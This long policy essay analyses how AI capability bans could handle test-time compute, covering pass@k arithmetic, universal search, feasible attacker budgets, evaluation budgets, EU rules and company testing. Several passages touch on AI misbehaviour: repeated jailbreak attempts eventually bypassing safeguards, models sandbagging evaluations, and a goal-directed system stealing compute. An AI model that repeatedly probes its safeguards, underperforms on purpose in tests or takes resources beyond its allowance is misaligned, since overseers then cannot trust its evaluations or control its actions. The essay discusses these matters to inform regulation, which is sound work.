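They could instead lower the limit in line with AI prices, but this would defeat its purpose. If the limit is $1,000, a system that does the task for $4,560 is legal. If both figures fall 50-fold a year, then after two years the limit is 40 cents and the task costs $1.82, so the system is still legal even though almost anyone can afford to use it. The result would also depend on which estimate of the price decline the formula used. After one year, a $1,000 limit would fall to $37 under one of Ruiloba Portilla's two weighted averages and to 3 cents under the other.

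Raising the limit would work better, because the law would cover abilities while they were still expensive. But if the limit rose 50-fold a year, $1,000 would become $2.5 million after two years and $125 million after three. Before long the limit would exceed what any offender could spend, and the law would in effect prohibit the ability at any price.

A fixed sum might be more useful as the basis for a warning. If prices fall by a factor of r each year and a government wants t years to prepare, it should act once the price of the task falls to r<sup>t</sup> times the sum it is worried about. For two years' notice of a $1,000 attack, the median fall of 50-fold a year gives a trigger price of $2.5 million, so the $100,000 attack on HAWK would have set off the warning. The slowest of Epoch AI's trends gives a trigger price of $81,000, and the attack would have been slightly too expensive to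 set off the warning. The fastest gives $810 million, which is more than almost anyone would spend on a test.

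## The view that the limit should hold at any budget

A price limit leaves a dangerous system legal for as long as it is expensive to run. Some of the best-known proposals to ban superintelligence make no such exception. In its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the technology as AI vastly more capable than humans. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the institute's definition as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a MIRI text with the same training limits as the agreement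 by Scher and colleagues, covers any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". None of these definitions mentions how much compute, time or money the system may use.

A good reason to leave the budget out of the limit is that a catastrophe does the same harm whether the run that caused it cost a thousand dollars or a billion. The system has to succeed only once, and the draft treaty's notes compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A high price also offers little lasting protection, because prices fall and nobody can recall published weights. A system with goals of its own might earn or steal more compute than its owner meant to give it.

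The draft treaty is enforced through FLOP limits on training. It presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds those limits is trying to build superintelligence, so enforcement doesn't depend on testing systems against the treaty's definition of superintelligence. The definition states the treaty's purpose. A rule that judged finished models by what they can do at any budget would rely much more on the definition.

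### Ten thousand attempts

If a model succeeds at a prohibited task with probability p on each independent attempt, the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, can be turned round to give the number of attempts needed for a chance q of at least one success:

k = log(1 − q) ÷ log(1 − p).

With p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in 100 attempts, 63% in 10,000, and 99% in about 46,000. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would almost certainly report that the model could not do the task, even though an offender with 460 times the tester's budget would almost certainly succeed.

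Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the early large experiment on this. They gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage:

| Model and task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
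| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairing real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

The best system at the time repaired 43% of the software problems with one attempt, so a weaker model overtook it through repetition alone. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. Brown and colleagues checked for this on easier word problems. They read 105 chains of reasoning from a larger model that had reached correct answers, and more than 90% were sound. But all eight Pythia models scored zero on the programming problems even after 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

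Coverage usually rose smoothly over several orders of magnitude, which is odd, because the formula predicts something much more abrupt. If p is 0.5, ten attempts reduce the chance of failure to 0.1% and twenty reduce it to one in a million. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that individual problems do behave this way. The average behaves differently because problems vary in difficulty, and those with a tiny p stay unsolved long after the rest. Once k is large, the unsolved share follows a power law,

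unsolved share ≈ a × k<sup>−b</sup>,

where b depends on how many problems have a p close to zero. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1). That is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how much variation in difficulty matters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

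A legal limit on one prohibited task concerns a single success probability, p, so the smooth curve for a whole benchmark is a poor guide to how the model will perform on that task. The model may look incapable of the task over a wide range of budgets and then become reliable as the budget grows by another two or three orders of magnitude.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks on a model's safeguards. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that prompts meant to bypass them often fail on a single attempt but can approach 100% success when repeated. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, one small Llama model eventually complied with all 159 harmful requests.

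### A program that solves everything

Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. This includes an untrained model. If it picks at random from 100,000 tokens, it will write a particular 1,000-token program about once in 10<sup>5,000</sup> attempts.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a stronger result in the early 1970s, and it needs no language model. Levin's universal search works on any task for which a computer can check an answer:

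1. List all possible computer programs, starting with the shortest.
2. Run them all in turn, giving each program half as much time for every extra bit of length.
3. Check whatever they produce, and stop when an answer passes.

Some program on the list is the best one for the task, and the search must eventually give it enough time to finish. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the guarantee as

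time for universal search ≤ 2<sup>L</sup> × time for the best program,

where L is the length of the best program in bits. If that program is 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters, and runs in one second, the search could take 2<sup>1,000</sup> seconds, which is about 10<sup>301</sup>. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) recounts that Levin published the theorem without explaining how to build such an algorithm. Levin's teacher, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, thought the idea too abstract, according to Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*.

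A rule against any system that could break a cipher at any budget would therefore prohibit a program of a few lines that anyone can write. It would also treat that program the same as Mythos Preview, since both eventually succeed. Achille and Soatto argue that for checkable tasks, the whole benefit of training is speed, which means that learning has no value if time doesn't matter. In their theory, every bit of information that the training data shares with the solution can halve the search time, so 30 bits can make the search a billion times faster.

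Levin suspects that the huge multiplier is avoidable. Human brains evolved for life in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they may have a fairly efficient universal method of guessing built in. If so, an AI could have one too. But that would be a discovery about how much compute a system needs to search, and a rule that ignores compute could not reflect it.

Supporters of the budget-free definitions can fairly reply that no court would read "could" so literally. When people say a burglar could open a safe, they don't mean by trying combinations for a million years. But a court that reads the word less literally adds a budget to the definition, and would have to decide how large that budget is.

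### Finding an answer and recognising it

A second weakness of universal search is that it needs a checker. So the argument doesn't apply to the draft treaty's own definition, because nobody can try a billion versions of a plan to destroy humanity and keep the one that works.

Without a checker, a model may produce a correct answer and still be unable to pick it out. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts per mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the system had to choose one answer, either by a vote or with a separately trained scoring model, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

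Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why voting stops improving. With enough attempts, a vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, further attempts only make the vote more likely to choose it. They found that a smaller Llama model produced a correct answer to 88% of problems within 256 attempts, but voting chose a correct answer for only 45%, and its accuracy was already close to that after 64 attempts.

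Most real checkers fall somewhere between a vote and a proof. They accept some wrong answers, and Iyengar gives a formula for what happens then. Let t be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system submits one accepted answer at random, its success rate can never exceed

t × p ÷ (t × p + f × (1 − p)),

however many attempts it makes. Take the earlier task with p = 0.0001, and a checker that accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in a thousand. The limit is about 9%, because wrong answers that pass outnumber right ones by ten to one. With a perfect checker, 46,000 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time.

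Asking several models to judge the answer may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of limit in programming. They let models retry until their code passed basic tests, then ran much more thorough ones. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. Even with unlimited retries, many of them would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers included a penalty for each false success, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty was larger than the benefit of a correct solution.

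How much protection this gives depends on the harm. Someone attacking a copy of a company's software on their own computer has a nearly perfect way to check each attempt, which is to see whether it works. Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK also had a nearly perfect check. Someone designing a pathogen would have to make and test each candidate in a laboratory, where a thousand attempts would be slow and conspicuous. Compute can still help them if it produces better simulations, because a computer can then check part of the work.

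### The largest budget anyone could assemble

In the sensible version of this view, the limit prohibits a model if it could do the task with any budget someone could assemble. This limit would not prohibit universal search or untrained networks, and it would still cover abilities that are too expensive for most people. But applying it requires estimating the largest feasible budget.

The world's AI chips set an upper bound. The draft treaty measures them in H100-equivalents, each able to perform 990 trillion operations a second. Suppose the world has 100 million of them. This assumption is meant to be high. At the treaty's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s, that many would cost about $3 trillion. The treaty would produce an actual count, since it gives members 120 days to inventory every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

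If the chips run at a tenth of their top speed for a year, they perform

10<sup>8</sup> chips × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

This is about 300 times Aguirre's cap on the total computation behind one output. But even if each step took a single FLOP, universal search with this much computation would be guaranteed to find only programs up to about 98 bits (12 characters) long.

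For a trained model, it amounts to an enormous number of attempts. The table assumes that the model has 100 billion active parameters, that each attempt uses 100 million tokens (the budget AISI used for The Last Ones), and that each chip rents for $3.50 an hour, as MIRI's figures imply. The last column gives the smallest p at which the offender would probably succeed at least once.

| H100s used for a year | Rent | FLOP | Attempts | Smallest p for a likely success |
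|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $490,000 | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 160,000 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 16 million | 1 in 23 million |
| 100 million | $3.1 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 16 billion | 1 in 23 billion |

If the world has only 10 million H100-equivalents, the number of attempts in the last row falls to 1.6 billion, and the other rows don't change. The number of attempts is probably somewhat too high in every row, because the calculation leaves out the extra computation needed to process long texts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds a separate term for this. On the other hand, the table treats attempts as independent, and an agent that learned from its failures could do better.

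The last row is an upper bound, because nobody could use every chip in the world for a year. For most harms, legislators would do better to ask which offender they are worried about. A criminal group might have the budget in the first row, a large company the budget in the third, and a government might have more. There is a case for using the last row for human extinction, because the harm from being wrong would be so great. But it would be absurd to ban a model because it could break into a company network once using all the chips on Earth.

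Chip controls would also change the answer. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would monitor every cluster above 16 H100s, so an offender acting in secret would be limited to roughly the first row. A model that is too dangerous without the treaty might be acceptable once it is in force.

### Proving that a model cannot do something

Even the first row is hard to test. If a model fails n times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. Suppose the law allows a 1% chance that an offender with 2,500 attempts succeeds. Then p must be below 1 in 250,000, and the tester needs 750,000 failures in a row to show this. That is 300 times the offender's budget, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for one task, which exceeds the training compute at which the EU's extra duties apply to a model. To rule out an offender with 1,000 chips, the tester would need 300,000 chips for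 a year.

The obvious alternative, running fewer attempts and extrapolating, generally cannot give a definite answer without assumptions about how difficulty varies, even with an unlimited number of test problems. Singh and Singh (2026) prove this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Suppose 40% of problems remain unsolved after 16 attempts each. If those problems are all impossible, 40% will still be unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If instead every problem in the test has the same modest chance of being solved on each attempt, almost none will remain unsolved.

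Knowing how often the model solved each of the other problems narrows the range of possible failure rates, but not always by much. Singh and Singh calculated this range for four sets of results from the experiment by Brown and colleagues. When they projected from 16 attempts per problem to 1,000, the highest possible failure rate was 1.5 times the lowest in one case and more than 2,600 times in another. With 64 attempts per problem, the range became very small on some sets.

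Schaeffer and colleagues found that forecasters can estimate the power law just as well with 100 to 10,000 times less compute if they assume a particular spread of difficulty. When Singh and Singh tried a common assumption of this kind, it somewhat overstated the remaining failures on three sets and understated them at least 85-fold on the fourth. For a safety regulator, understating failures is the less worrying error, because it makes the model look more capable than it is.

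These methods all use the problems a model sometimes solves to estimate how it will do on the rest. They are much less useful for a single prohibited task at which the model has never succeeded, unless the tester can find easier versions that are close enough to the real task.

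## The view that capability should be tested at a stated budget

On this view, legislators would write a test budget into the law, such as 100 million tokens or $10,000, because anyone with enough money can measure what a model does at a given budget, while no tester can show that it would fail at every budget. Regulators would test each model on the prohibited task up to that budget, allow a margin for error, and ban the model if its result exceeded the legal limit.

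Ord suggests a milder version, in which tests of specific tasks with large inference budgets help decide which models face extra duties. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown proposed that evaluators plot performance against compute and that companies update their safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. Slides from the Stanford course CS224R (2026) show that run times have grown from seconds for OpenAI's o1 to minutes for o3 and days or weeks for current agent systems.

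### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks on a budget of $10 per task, and gains 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase. With a budget of B dollars,

score = 40 + 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(B ÷ 10).

If the law bans models that score 70% or more, the verdict depends on the budget:

| Budget per task | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | Legal |
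| $100 | 50% | Legal |
| $1,000 | 60% | Legal |
| $10,000 | 70% | Illegal |
| $100,000 | 80% | Illegal |

A law that specified the 70% figure but not the budget would leave the decision to whoever chose the budget, and a developer would have good reason to choose $1,000.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise governments and companies to build margins of safety into such lines, because estimates of risk are uncertain. A regulator could do this by lowering the line to 60% or by testing at ten times the budget that worries it. In this example the two come to the same thing. In general, if a model gains b points per tenfold increase, a margin of m points covers a user who spends

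10<sup>m/b</sup>

times the stated budget. For a model that gains 20 points per tenfold increase, a 10-point margin covers only about three times the budget. It is therefore safer to express this part of the margin as a multiple of the budget.

The regulator also needs to allow for chance. With 100 tasks, a measured score of 60% is compatible with a true score of about 50% to 70%, so sampling error could use up a 10-point margin even if no one exceeded the stated budget. Using 400 tasks would halve that uncertainty but cost four times as much.

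### Stale evaluations

*The Inference Gap*, a position paper at ICML 2026, explains how an approval can go out of date while the model stays the same. A developer tests a model at one budget before release and later offers customers a higher one. Because the weights have not changed, a rule about training would not prompt a new test, but the old results no longer describe what customers can do. In the example above, a regulator might approve the model based on its 50% result at $100. If the developer then raised the limit to $10,000, the product would reach the prohibited level without further training.

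*The Inference Gap* illustrates this with a hacking agent. Its underlying model scores below the danger line when tested alone on a normal budget. The developer then connects it to the web and lets it run code, so it can look for ways into a system, try them, and read about newly disclosed software flaws. Each step may involve a separate call to the model, so a test of single calls would miss what the whole sequence can achieve.

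The paper proposes three reforms:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that anyone can set for a single call to the model, with signed specifications and logs as proof.
- They would test for dangerous capabilities at several budgets, up to the largest one they offer.
- For high-risk uses, they would keep full records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

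The second reform directly addresses staleness, provided that a higher limit triggers a new test. The first has a weakness because it covers the budget for each call. OpenAI's o3 preview reached its higher score on the ARC puzzles through more attempts, not longer ones, so OpenAI could have declared the same per-call budget at both settings. The developer would have to declare the total budget for a task, including repeated attempts and any other models used.

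The paper also overstates how much compute agents use when it suggests that their inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model. That can be true of the total across all users, but a single task uses only a tiny fraction of the training compute. The case for testing at larger budgets holds without this claim, since small amounts of compute can be enough to change a result.

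*The Inference Gap* acknowledges that the declarations work only where the developer controls the computers. For models with published weights, it asks for disclosure in the model's documentation, which would not stop anyone from exceeding the tested budget. The records of reasoning may also be inaccurate, because the steps a model writes down are not necessarily the ones that produced its answer.

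### What EU law already allows

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, by means such as "adapting test-time compute". They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario under assessment. They must also give testers "adequate compute budgets" for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

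The Code gives no figure for an adequate budget. A test for misuse by a lone criminal needs a smaller budget than a test for misuse by a government, and developers initially decide which to prepare for. But the Code describes one adversary in detail, to help protect models against outside attack: about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A regulator could use €1 million as the testing budget. AISI's shorter hacking exercises cost about $10 per attempt on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so even a tenth of that budget would pay for roughly 10,000 attempts.

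The Code also helps prevent evaluations from going out of date. Under the opening principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, developers are expected to consider the computing resources available to a model in use. They must also carry out lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They may define these points by inference compute, but they are free to use another measure instead, such as calendar dates.

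The AI Act allows a model to be classified as a "systemic risk" without relying on training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which testers can establish with benchmarks and other suitable tools. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the class.

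The Commission could use this power to designate a model like DeepSeek-R1 based on its capabilities. *The Inference Gap* estimates that R1's training used about a third of the FLOP that would trigger the presumption, yet R1 matched o1's reported performance. Ord notes that California's SB 53 offers no similar option.

The Commission has only recently had the means to use this power. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that the scientific panel was formally established in June 2026, with 60 experts. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can contest a designation only after at least six months and only with new reasons.

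Article 51 is a poor model for a ban because it triggers duties without prohibiting anything, and because its standard rises as the best models improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so an ability that qualified in 2026 might not qualify in 2028, even though it would be no less dangerous. The comparison also needs a common budget, since a model given $1,000 per task might match a leading model given only $10.

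Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for designation, beginning with a model's parameters, training data and training compute. It is hard to tell from these three what the model can do with a longer run. But Article 51 requires the Commission to update the Act's thresholds and add benchmarks as technology changes, and the Commission could probably use this power to specify a benchmark together with a budget. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter have urged the Commission to explore thresholds based on capability, mainly because they expect hundreds of models to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a few years. They had written the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind.

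### What the companies have tested

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared how AI companies reported their safety tests in November 2025. It covered eight models, including these three, which their developers have since replaced:

| Company and model | Hacking tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits | Five attempts per question in a virology test; longer reasoning in tests on weapons and alignment |
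| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts per challenge | Several attempts per task in tests of AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts | 50 retries in tests of deception; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in machine-learning research |

All three companies gave their models more than one quick try. Google DeepMind's research tests compared two ways of dividing a total of about 32 hours into runs. The institute found no mention of such methods for the models it examined from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

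But the number of attempts is only part of a budget. Twelve attempts might use 100,000 tokens or a billion, depending on how long each may run. Twelve attempts are also too few to measure rare successes. If a model fails a challenge 12 times, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 22%, with 95% confidence. Even after 50 failures, that chance could be nearly 6%. At either rate, someone with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

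None of the methods in the comparison projects results to budgets larger than those tested. The companies reported results within their chosen limits and did not estimate how much further a determined user could get, although Google concedes in its 2026 framework that such a user may try harder than its testers.

Reporting in 2026 covers effort in more detail. METR (2026), a review of ways to measure AI agents, describes the system card in which Anthropic reports its tests of Claude Opus 5. The card compares the model's results on AI research tasks with what a person achieved after a fixed time, such as 8 or 40 hours. The model's budget should be stated as clearly as the person's. OpenAI published a curve for a geometry problem showing how the probability of a solution changed with test-time compute. The same kind of chart for hacking or biology would be more useful to a regulator.

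### How evaluators choose a budget

AISI used to stop models after 2.5 million tokens in its shorter hacking exercises. Until late 2025, this limit probably made the results only slightly less accurate. AISI explains that many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and a larger budget mostly added expense. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed, so AISI began testing with much higher limits.

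AISI still had a reason to keep the lower cap for some purposes. METR quotes its explanation that, without the cap, models succeed so often that the length of task they can manage becomes impossible to calculate. A low budget can work well for ranking models or following a trend, but it would be the wrong choice for a ban because it keeps scores low by cutting off the work the ban is meant to cover.

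McFadyen and colleagues varied the token budget by task. They allowed 5 million tokens for difficult exam questions, 10 million for advanced mathematics and 30 million for repairs to real software. They also drew on AISI's hacking results at 50 million and 100 million tokens. These limits covered everything the model read and wrote, but not the tokens other models used to grade its answers.

The time a task takes a person gives some guidance on what token budget to start with. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. The Last Ones fits this pattern fairly well, since it takes an expert 20 hours and a model at least 30 million tokens. If a law set a single budget of 100 million tokens, a model would therefore have a reasonable chance at a two-day intrusion but far too few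 tokens for a project of several weeks. AISI has checked the pattern only in hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a great deal.

Evaluators can also raise the budget until further increases stop helping. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", for which it checks whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its compute grows. McFadyen and colleagues use a numerical test for this, based on the last doubling before the limit:

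remaining growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(2).

Under one proposed standard, a model's score has plateaued when it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, its score is still rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the test stopped too early. On the shorter hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving faster than the 1-point threshold at 50 million tokens, so by this standard even AISI's enlarged budget was too small to measure their full capability.

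METR's review describes problems with two ways of summarizing a curve of performance against test-time compute as a single number. A score at a fixed budget is sufficient if the curve flattens early but misleading otherwise. A score at the plateau is meaningless for a model that never reaches one. METR's own research on task length used plateau scores, giving models enough tokens for their success rate to level off.

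In July 2026, METR researchers introduced another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as people given the same money. Models tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones. Suppose human experts score 10% on the hacking tasks with a $10 budget, and gain 20 points with each tenfold increase. They match the model from the earlier example at $10,000. If they gain 16 points instead, they don't match it until $1 million. So a small error in measuring the experts would change the result a hundredfold, which makes the measure too unstable for a legal threshold. It also stops working once a model beats people at every budget.

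Money is the easiest unit for comparing models with people, and METR mostly uses it. AISI's token limits are easier to reproduce, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. METR adds that the total should ideally include other costs, such as running experiments. Including them would make a large difference in biology, where laboratory work could quickly use up a $10,000 budget.

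A legal test would also have to specify whether the model is told its budget. AISI can work out a curve of success against budget from one long run by recording when the model solved each task. METR points out that this gives the same results as separate, shorter runs only if expectations about the budget don't affect how the model works. People plan a job differently when they have a week than when they have a day, and an agent may do the same.

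### Expensive tests and richer users

Testing 100 tasks at $10,000 each could cost $1 million. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition, which would raise the cost to as much as $5 million, although runs that succeed early cost less. MIRI estimates that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the draft agreement's ceiling, costs about $1 million, so testing could cost five times as much as training a model at that ceiling. For a model trained with 100 times as much compute, testing would add about 5% to the training cost. The expense is therefore a serious objection mainly for small developers.

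Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes one way to save money. Researchers found that they could cut the compute for HELM, a large set of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. They then designed a procedure that starts with cheap tests and uses thorough ones only where they matter. A regulator could do the same, but ranking models is easier than deciding whether one has exceeded a capability threshold. A model that scores only 10% at $100 looks harmless, but if it gains 30 points with each tenfold increase in budget, it will reach 70% at $10,000. The cheap tests would have to cover at least two budgets to show how fast the score was rising.

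AISI is developing methods for predicting high-budget results from lower-budget tests, but still lists this as an open question. If a model's score levels off at 65%, a straight-line projection from lower budgets would lead to a ban even though the model never reaches 70%. Scores can also rise faster than projected. On The Last Ones, the number of completed runs was zero at every budget below 30 million tokens, so nobody could have predicted from it that models would finish. Partial credit for each of the 32 steps would have given some warning. Projections are better suited to choosing which models need the high-budget test than to deciding which to ban.

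Some users will spend more than the tested budget. In the example, a user with 100 times that budget gains another 20 points. A company that hosts its own model could agree to limit spending on any one task to the tested budget. Users who run published weights themselves face no such limit, and the same money will buy more computation later. If chip costs fall by 30% a year, $10,000 will buy six times as much after five years, adding nearly 8 points. For models with published weights, the regulator would have to test at the budget it expects people to have for as long as the weights remain in use.

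A better harness could raise scores by more than any reasonable margin allows for. NVIDIA's agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from 30% to 100%. If each tenfold increase in budget adds 10 points, matching that gain would take ten million times the budget. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and regard their results as a lower bound. An approval would therefore have to expire after a fixed period, or when a much better harness appeared. A larger budget also wouldn't solve the problem of a model deliberately doing badly in tests. Under the Code, developers are asked to guard against that separately.

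MIRI's objection, that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, applies fully here. The Code reduces the problem somewhat, because developers can set trigger points by training compute and so test a model during training. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. Even so, a company might discover at the last test that it has a prohibited model, which someone could steal before the company destroyed it. A stated budget gives regulators a workable way to decide whether to allow a model's release, but they would still need a limit on training to prevent anyone from creating a prohibited model.

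## How far extra test-time compute raises a fixed model

All five views depend on how much a finished model improves as a user gives it more test-time compute. In Ord's example, using 10,000 times more test-time compute makes up for 1,000 times less training compute. Researchers largely agree on how much training compute test-time compute can replace when the increases are small, but not on how far this substitution continues.

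### Early estimates

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much test-time compute it takes to replace training compute. According to Ruiloba Portilla, they concluded that one or two orders of magnitude more test-time compute could replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that the tradeoff varies too much between techniques and subjects for a precise general figure.

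Training compute and test-time compute can replace each other only within limits. On a chart with one on each axis, a line through all the combinations that produce the same score slopes in the middle, where more of one makes up for less of the other. Towards each end, the line runs parallel to an axis, and adding more of one no longer saves any of the other. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the useful middle part often spans a few orders of magnitude.

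Another early study, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, covered ways to improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a tool or picking the best of several answers. These typically improved results on relevant tests by the same amount as training with 5 to 30 times more compute. Most didn't make the model more expensive to run, but some multiplied the running cost by up to about 100.

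In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that whether extra test-time compute can replace more training depends on how hard a problem is for the model. With well-allocated test-time compute, a small model could beat one 14 times larger on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little, and using the compute for more training worked better.

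### The August 2026 survey

Reasoning models have since produced far more data. Ruiloba Portilla combined test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The project was part of a MIRI fellowship and examined an assumption behind MIRI's own draft treaty. The main analysis used four tests: GPQA Diamond (science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions), and a test of reasoning about long documents.

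For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used, averaged the ten best scores in each band, and joined these averages into a curve of score against tokens. Ruiloba Portilla drew separate curves for models with different amounts of training compute, and for models from different half-years.

The case for training limits depends on two findings from these curves. Models with more training compute score higher at every token budget, and scores plateau in every period. In most half-years, the run that used the most tokens did not get the best score. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. Over time, the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens shrank steadily on AIME but rose and fell on the other tests.

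The number of tokens used to reach the best score generally grew over time, except on the long-document test. So the point at which extra tokens stop helping seems to be rising, as Ord expected. But each figure comes from a single top-scoring run and could easily be unrepresentative.

### The price of one order of magnitude

On GPQA Diamond, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens two groups of models needed to score 70%. Models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts give

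log<sub>10</sub>(1,600,000 ÷ 111,300) = log<sub>10</sub>(14.4) ≈ 1.16.

A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of about 25, not 14. Test-time compute is a somewhat better substitute for training at the corrected rate than at the published one.

If the same rate held over the three orders of magnitude in Ord's example, test-time compute would increase by a factor of 14.4<sup>3</sup>, or about 3,000. With the published figure of 1.4, the factor would be 10<sup>4.2</sup>, or about 16,000. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between the two. Other estimates give a wider range. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* cites two estimates that 1,000 times more test-time compute matches 100 times more training.

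| Estimate | Orders of test-time compute per order of training | Extra test-time compute to replace three orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, long-document test | 1 | 1,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond, from the token counts | 1.16 | 3,000 times |
| Ord's 10,000-fold example | 1.33 | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond, as published | 1.4 | 16,000 times |
| Estimates that Ord cites | 1.5 | 32,000 times |
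| Villalobos and Atkinson | 1 to 2 | 1,000 to 1 million times |

The GPQA figure is less precise than it looks. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so models in the two groups could be 0.5 to 1.5 orders apart. That alone means the rate could be between 0.8 and 2.3. The training compute of most models with secret weights is also an outsider's estimate.

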